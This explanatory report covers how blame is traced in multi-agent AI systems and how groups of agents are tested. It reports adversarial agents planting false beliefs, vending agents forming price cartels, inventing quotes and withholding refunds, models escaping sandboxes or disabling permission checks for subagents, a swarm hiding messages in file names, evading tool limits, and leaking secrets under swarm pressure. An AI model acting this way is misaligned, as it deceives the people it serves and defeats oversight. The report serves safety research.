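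Removing an average of 2.7 messages lowered the violation rate in these 485 cases from 98% to 9%. It also raised the share of correct decisions about whether to deploy, the agents' actual task, from 20% to 79%. In the redundant cases, removing only the most necessary message left the violation rate at 93%. But in a second unscripted task, agents approving requests broke no rule in 1,800 decisions, so the 61% comes from one model doing one task.

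Redundancy was even more common in logs from Terrarium, an environment in which agents schedule meetings through a shared board. Adversarial agents had repeatedly claimed that a participant was away all week. In 188 of the 220 cases that Chidichimo tested, the false belief rested on redundant messages. Removing the messages CDA selected cut false answers from 58% to 2%, but those messages made up about half of each conversation. Removing the same number of messages, chosen by highest individual score, reduced them to 4%, so searching over combinations added little once the number to delete was known.

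### Unfamiliar tasks, joint causes and correct decisions

Chidichimo tuned CDA's thresholds on tasks about audits and backups, then tested it on tasks about access and payments. Its removals still worked on the new tasks, leaving a violation rate of 8%, but it was worse at finding the complete planted group. It exactly identified 65% of redundant pairs, down from 87%, and 62% of joint pairs, down from 77%. It identified none of the four qualifying joint triples.

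An owner doesn't need a complete explanation to prevent a joint decision, because removing one essential message is enough. But a partial explanation is less useful for preventing a repeat, because the messages CDA missed could later combine with a new one.

The removals were also less effective in longer conversations. In conversations of 100 messages, they lowered violations from 47% to 3%, but at 200 messages they lowered violations only to 21%.

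CDA also disrupts good decisions. Chidichimo applied it to recorded games of Among Us, in which crewmates try to vote out hidden impostors. Removing the information behind a wrong vote reduced repeats of that vote from 89% to 39%, but 63% of the new votes were still against a crewmate. Removing the information behind a correct vote reduced repeats of that vote from 92% to 54%. CDA finds what supports a decision, right or wrong, so someone has to judge the decision first.

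Its explanations of these votes were not very stable either. When Chidichimo repeated the analysis of 40 wrong votes with new samples, CDA chose exactly the same removal in only 41% to 63% of the cases that qualified both times. (Chidichimo works for Artificial Societies, which funded the study, and holds equity in it.)

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory, divides an outcome among its contributors. It is calculated by adding the messages in every possible order and averaging how much support each one contributes when it is added. In the refund example, the first redundant post adds 3 points and the second adds 1, while the first joint post adds nothing and the second adds 4. Every post therefore has a Shapley value of 2, although the owner has to delete both redundant posts but only one of the joint posts.

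Removing messages according to their estimated Shapley values, using the same number of model evaluations as CDA, left a violation rate of 21% in the constructed conversations, compared with 6% for CDA. But Shapley sampling was slightly better at identifying the supporting messages on the unfamiliar tasks. It found the exact group in 74% of cases, compared with 69% for CDA, though only Shapley sampling was given the size of the group.

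Shapley values correct an error that comes from testing one step at a time. If a failure needs two bad steps, undoing either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible and their measured effects add up to about twice the total effect. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) built an artificial example with two such steps and a third, irrelevant one. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two bad steps and about 0 for the third.

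### Deleting a message or rerunning what followed

CDA deletes a message but keeps everything that other agents wrote after reading it. If three agents have repeated a false post, deleting the original may change nothing, even though the three might not have written their posts without it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that removing a set of agents does not fully define what they contributed, because contributions depend on the order of the work.

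Shah's software instead returns to one step, has the model choose again and reruns everything after it. This captures indirect effects, but rerunning from an early, irrelevant step also gives the agent a new chance at the later step that mattered, so the early step seems to affect the outcome. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome.

Chidichimo partly addresses indirect influence by tracing the deciding agent's own earlier posts back to what it had read. Another agent's message appeared directly in the explanation for 74% of the unscripted violations, and tracing raised that share to 95%. Tracing identifies the probable sources of a post's content, but Chidichimo did not test whether deleting those sources would have changed the final decision.

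A log of which agents read which messages would be even weaker evidence. In the three-agent teams that Zhang studied, the agents usually checked a colleague's claim against the code before acting on it, so an agent could read a message and then act on its own findings.

### Which agents make such outcomes more likely

An agent whose post was essential to one bad decision may have prevented ten others. To learn whether an agent or a model makes bad outcomes more common, an experimenter has to replace it and compare many complete runs, as in the previous section.

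*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) varied the number of adversarial agents advising an agent that made the final decision. On ambiguous questions about race and ethnicity, the deciding agent was right 99% of the time with either no adversaries or two, 67% with three, and 28% with five. Adding the third adversary lowered accuracy sharply, although nothing suggests that it was more persuasive than the first two. An agent's effect depends on which others are present, so an experimenter measuring that effect has to vary the other agents too.

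Zhang compared teams that mixed three models with teams of three GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The mixed teams noticed that their task contradicted itself in 19 of 21 runs, and the Sol teams in 14 of 21. This is the right kind of comparison, but the difference could be due to chance.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) studied extreme events, such as market crashes, in simulated economies, markets and social networks. They replayed each run many times, replacing different sets of actions with safe ones, and added up the Shapley values of each agent's actions. A small subset of agents usually accounted for most of the risk. But Tang and colleagues selected runs that had ended badly, so their scores explain those events and do not show how often the same agents cause trouble.

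The answer can also depend on which agents the analyst includes. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) divided the credit for a topic's popularity among 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. The 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the credit. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 100 users drawn from the most visible accounts, users from that top 10% received 48%. The researchers also warn that a large share of the credit does not mean the outcome would have been different without those users.

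### Why a cause is not necessarily to blame

The agent that mentioned store credit was a necessary cause of the refund, but it only reported what a customer wanted. Holding the agent or its owner accountable would also require knowing what the agent was supposed to do.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, borrow the structure of negligence law. For each participant, they ask whether it had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. They grade the causal contribution as

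ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is a smallest group of messages whose change would have prevented the harm, and W is the set of other facts that the analyst has to hold fixed to show this. If either of two posts is enough, X contains both and each author gets ½. If the agent needs both, changing one is enough and each author gets 1. These grades measure degrees of involvement, so they don't have to add up to 1.

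The grade does not measure fault. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, their verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. People have to choose the standard, and replaying the log again cannot determine which one to use.

Duties also determine which omissions count as causes of a failure. Du and Chen ran teams in which three agents solved a maths problem and a fourth had a duty to combine their answers correctly. After they introduced faults, 138 of 145 failures had two causes, the agent that made the mistake and the one that should have stopped it. Without that duty, there would be little reason to blame the fourth agent for not stopping the mistake.

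Causal evidence can implicate a participant that someone has framed. Du and Chen describe an agent that causes harm only after a particular colleague posts a message, and then cites that message. The harm would not have happened without the colleague's post. Du and Chen's system therefore finds a participant culpable only if its own conduct breached a duty.

This protection assumes that the record is complete and that nobody has stolen the keys participants use to sign their messages. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through file names, which a log of official messages would have missed. Even a perfect record of their posts could not settle whether OpenAI should have left monitoring on, because that depends on what precautions a developer owes to others. Du and Chen intend their verdicts as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, who would still have to divide liability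 among the companies involved.

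## What developers test now, and what a passed test covers

The main public account of a developer's pre-release tests is the system card, a long report that the developer publishes with each new model. In August 2026, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote that these cards contained very little about groups of agents. Besides some basic capability tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, he knew of only one multi-agent test, Vending-Bench Arena.

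### What the system cards contain

His count is slightly too low. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has a section on multi-agent search, and its card for Opus 4.6 gives a score of 86.57% for a multi-agent version of BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. But these tests measure how well a team finds answers, not whether its members would lie, collude or copy one another's cheating.

The next card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September and followed the same pattern. It covers two versions of one model with different safeguards. Its capabilities chapter has a multi-agent section, but no heading in its alignment chapter refers to groups. Headings are only a rough guide to what was tested, since a test of one agent can include messages from others.

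Anthropic's alignment testing may have begun to cover swarms in November. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the card for the next versions in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, titles one section of the alignment chapter "The Anti-Swarm". However, a developer can also measure resistance to a swarm by testing one agent at a time.

All these later cards are Anthropic's, so they don't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has added group tests since August. Developers also study groups outside their system cards. Anthropic published its experiments on sabotage and price-fixing separately, and Google DeepMind published its study of 100 agents as research. A developer may know more about groups than it reports in its cards, but unless it repeats these experiments for each release, customers can't check how its newest model performs in them.

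Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. According to Anderson, the August 2026 report acknowledges that a model may become misaligned only in certain contexts. He considers the report thoughtful but thinks it underestimates the risk that very many copies fail together. Evidence that the model has no lasting hidden goal is little reassurance if one feature of a shared codebase can trigger the same misbehaviour in every agent that reads it.

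Public institutes and outside evaluators test some models before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They may not have tested how it behaves in groups. The institute's best-known finding about groups, that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across test runs, came from cybersecurity tests in which each run should have been separate.

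### Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the company Andon Labs, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock from suppliers, set prices and handle complaints, and can write to and trade with one another. Their instructions tell them to do whatever it takes to make money, and each agent's score is its final bank balance.

Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel with all three of its rivals. Its successor, Opus 4.7, made up price quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels, but it cited real prices, refunded every customer and still made more money than Opus 4.7. The instructions encouraged ruthlessness, but GPT-5.5 had the same instructions, so they can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 cheated its customers.

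Anderson reports that Anthropic blamed the misconduct on two kinds of training, one specific to business tasks and one meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the misconduct disappeared. Since it removed both together, this doesn't show which was responsible. The change may also have hurt performance, as Opus 4.8 did worse at the vending task than Opus 4.7, and one of its weaknesses was dealing with adversarial agents.

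Arena is a useful test of how a model behaves among competitors, but it is much less useful for judging how populations behave. The score measures each seller's profit and ignores the customers, so a cartel can raise every score. Someone has to read the logs to find the misconduct. Opus 4.6 had also deceived suppliers and withheld refunds in the version of the game without rivals, so of these three kinds of misconduct, only the cartel required a group. A contest among four sellers gives little indication of how 400 would behave.

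### A model, a configuration and a deployment

Suppose the refund agents from the earlier example pass the shop's test. The shop could use the result to support a claim about the model, the configuration it tested, or the agents now handling refunds. The table shows how three changes would affect each claim.

| Claim | Another model | More agents | A new channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model rarely breaks the approval rule in the tested situations | Void | Still true, but may not cover what agents now read | Still true, but may not cover what agents now read |
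| Twenty such agents, set up this way, rarely lose $5,000 in a week | Void, even if only some agents switch | Void, unless the test covered the new size | Void |
| The agents now at work are keeping to the rule | Needs new monitoring data | Needs new monitoring data | Needs new monitoring, including of the channel |

Successive versions of a model may behave very differently, so a claim about one can quickly become outdated. Anthropic tested several of its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But updates are not always improvements. On Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall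 than Opus 5, which came out earlier.

Misbehavior that is rare in one model's responses can still occur many times in a large population. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety controls in less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, including a few cases in which it started subagents with permission checks turned off. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a project in which Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to write an operating system. If each subagent gave 100 responses a day (an invented figure), a rate of 0.01% would mean 80 such cases in that project. A subagent without permission checks also changes what the rest of the group can do, which an average rate per response does not measure.

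To support a claim about a configuration, a test has to match the deployment's size and duration. The groups in Anthropic's game-building experiment had at most 80 agents and ran for 12 hours. That experiment supports few conclusions about a thousand agents working for eight days, even if they run on the same model.

A claim about a running deployment needs evidence from the deployment itself, because its agents build up memories and notes that no test contained. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It intends to publish such reports more often, between its regular risk reports. The frequency matters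 because a population of agents could change models several times in six months.

Monitoring has to cover the group as well as its members. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately fails to detect an attack split into harmless-looking parts. As far as he knows, all current monitoring follows agents separately.

Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The problem could be worse in a population because one suspicious agent can tell the others.

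### Testing agents that belong to different owners

The shop owns all its refund agents and can test them together. If those agents negotiate with suppliers' agents, the shop can't test the full population without the suppliers' help, because it doesn't know the instructions or memories of the suppliers' agents. The company that runs the marketplace is better placed to test them, because it could require new agents to spend time in a test market before they trade with real money, though an owner could still change an agent's instructions afterwards.

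Outsiders can at least test how different companies' models respond to a group. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes an experiment with nine models from six developers. Each tested agent had to fix a pricing program and was told never to share its secret access token. On a forum, 24 other agents offered to help if it shared the token and ran an installation script. In 181 trials, the tested agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

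This is evidence about individual models, because the experimenters counted what the tested agent did, not what the whole group produced. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents. A single agent making the same offer might have obtained the token just as often, which the experimenters could test by adding that condition. Most of the leaks came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, but about 20 trials per model is weak evidence for ranking the models.

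Others have put rival companies' models into the same game. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports on contests between teams running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The contests' designers published the software so that anyone can repeat them. The contests measure skill rather than alignment, but similar software could test for collusion or rule-breaking. An outsider running such a test could still only guess what instructions the real owners would give their agents.

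### What the law asks for

Legal duties to test AI mostly apply to individual models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, including through "adversarial testing of the model". California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise those assessments when they release a new frontier model, but developers can largely choose which tests to run. Anthropic's compliance framework covers the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

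The EU code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further by listing a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, or to end up in conflict or miscoordination with them, among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories therefore have a reason to investigate how their models behave towards other agents. But the code treats these as tendencies of a model, which a developer can study by showing one agent messages from scripted peers, so listing them doesn't by itself oblige anyone to test a population of agents.

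Anthropic released Fable 5.1 under this framework with multi-agent headings only in its chapter on capabilities. This suggests that Anthropic did not think either regime required a separate alignment test of groups, although a company's interpretation doesn't determine what the law requires.

Regulators would also have to decide what they are regulating. Franklin and Rachman (2026) write in *Q&A* that laws deal with individuals or organisations, and a swarm is neither. Their interview with the philosopher Christian List explores the possibility of treating some groups as agents with goals of their own, as we already do with companies. But a company has a register of directors and employees, while the membership of the Hugging Face swarm changed by the hour. A duty to test the swarm would need a rule for who belongs to it and who must pay for the test.

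### Better models, better tests or better rules

People who accept that groups can misbehave disagree about what to do first. Some think developers should concentrate on the conduct of each model. A forum comment, *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, argues that the Hugging Face attackers were each willing to break the law to reach their goal, and that, as far as its writer knows, no group dynamic caused this. A better argument is that improving a model helps in every population it joins, including those nobody can test. Anthropic's newer models ended their turf wars in truces more often, and with Opus 4.5 most of the ethics gap between teams and single agents closed in two of three kinds of task.

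The comment is only partly right about Hugging Face. The agents were willing, but most joined only after one had shown that the attack could work. More generally, good conduct towards one group can be bad conduct towards another. If Anthropic's explanation of Arena is correct, teaching Claude to stand up to hostile agents contributed to its mistreatment of everyone else.

*Concerns About Personas, Multi-Agent Alignment, and Role Theory* argues that language models imitate people and so may take on new roles, as people do, when others come to expect certain behaviour from them. A school bully may be kind at Scout camp, for example, and a test at the camp would miss the bullying. Developers could prevent such shifts by resetting agents often, but would then lose much of the benefit of teams whose members adapt and specialise. The post concludes that aligning single agents is necessary but not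 sufficient for aligning groups of them. Its analogy with human roles is speculative, but the objection about lost benefits applies to any method that keeps agents from changing.

Shen and colleagues want developers to test groups separately, and so does Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author of the study on group size. In Quadir's announcement of that study, Baronchelli compares testing a single model to studying one car to understand a traffic jam. He argues that testing one group size isn't enough either, because behaviour can change qualitatively as the group grows. His argument is strong where one company owns the whole population and can afford the tests.

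There are too many possible populations to test them all. Ten group sizes, five mixtures of models and eight combinations of channels give 400 configurations. Running each the 299 times needed for a 1% bound on its failure rate would take 119,600 runs. The results would also soon be out of date, since Anthropic alone released Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in under four months. Lookup tables and forecasts from logs can narrow the search, but most configurations would still go untested.

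Others would start with the environment that agents share. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a catch. The next time, fewer captains may turn back, though nobody's values have changed. They accept that safer models make the ecosystem safer, but want equal investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact. The simulated users who copied successful strategies in large groups behaved like the captains.

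Google DeepMind's researchers reached a similar conclusion from their 100 agents. They propose rules backed by real sanctions, while keeping communication between agents open. Someone who read the objectors' complaints during the run and was able to remove fraudulent proofs could have acted on the first complaint.

Rules of this kind work best where one organisation controls the environment. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He proposes dividing powers among several institutions, as is done in markets. He also asks whether a person harmed by a decision that emerged from many agents could reach someone who can correct it.

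The role-theory post raises the hardest problem for environment design: designers have to get the incentives right separately for every context. People have had some success with this in markets but much less in social life. A sanction against cheating could also teach agents to hide it, or discourage honest agents from reporting mistakes. Designers can only find out whether a sanction has these effects by observing a population subject to it, so they still need to test groups.
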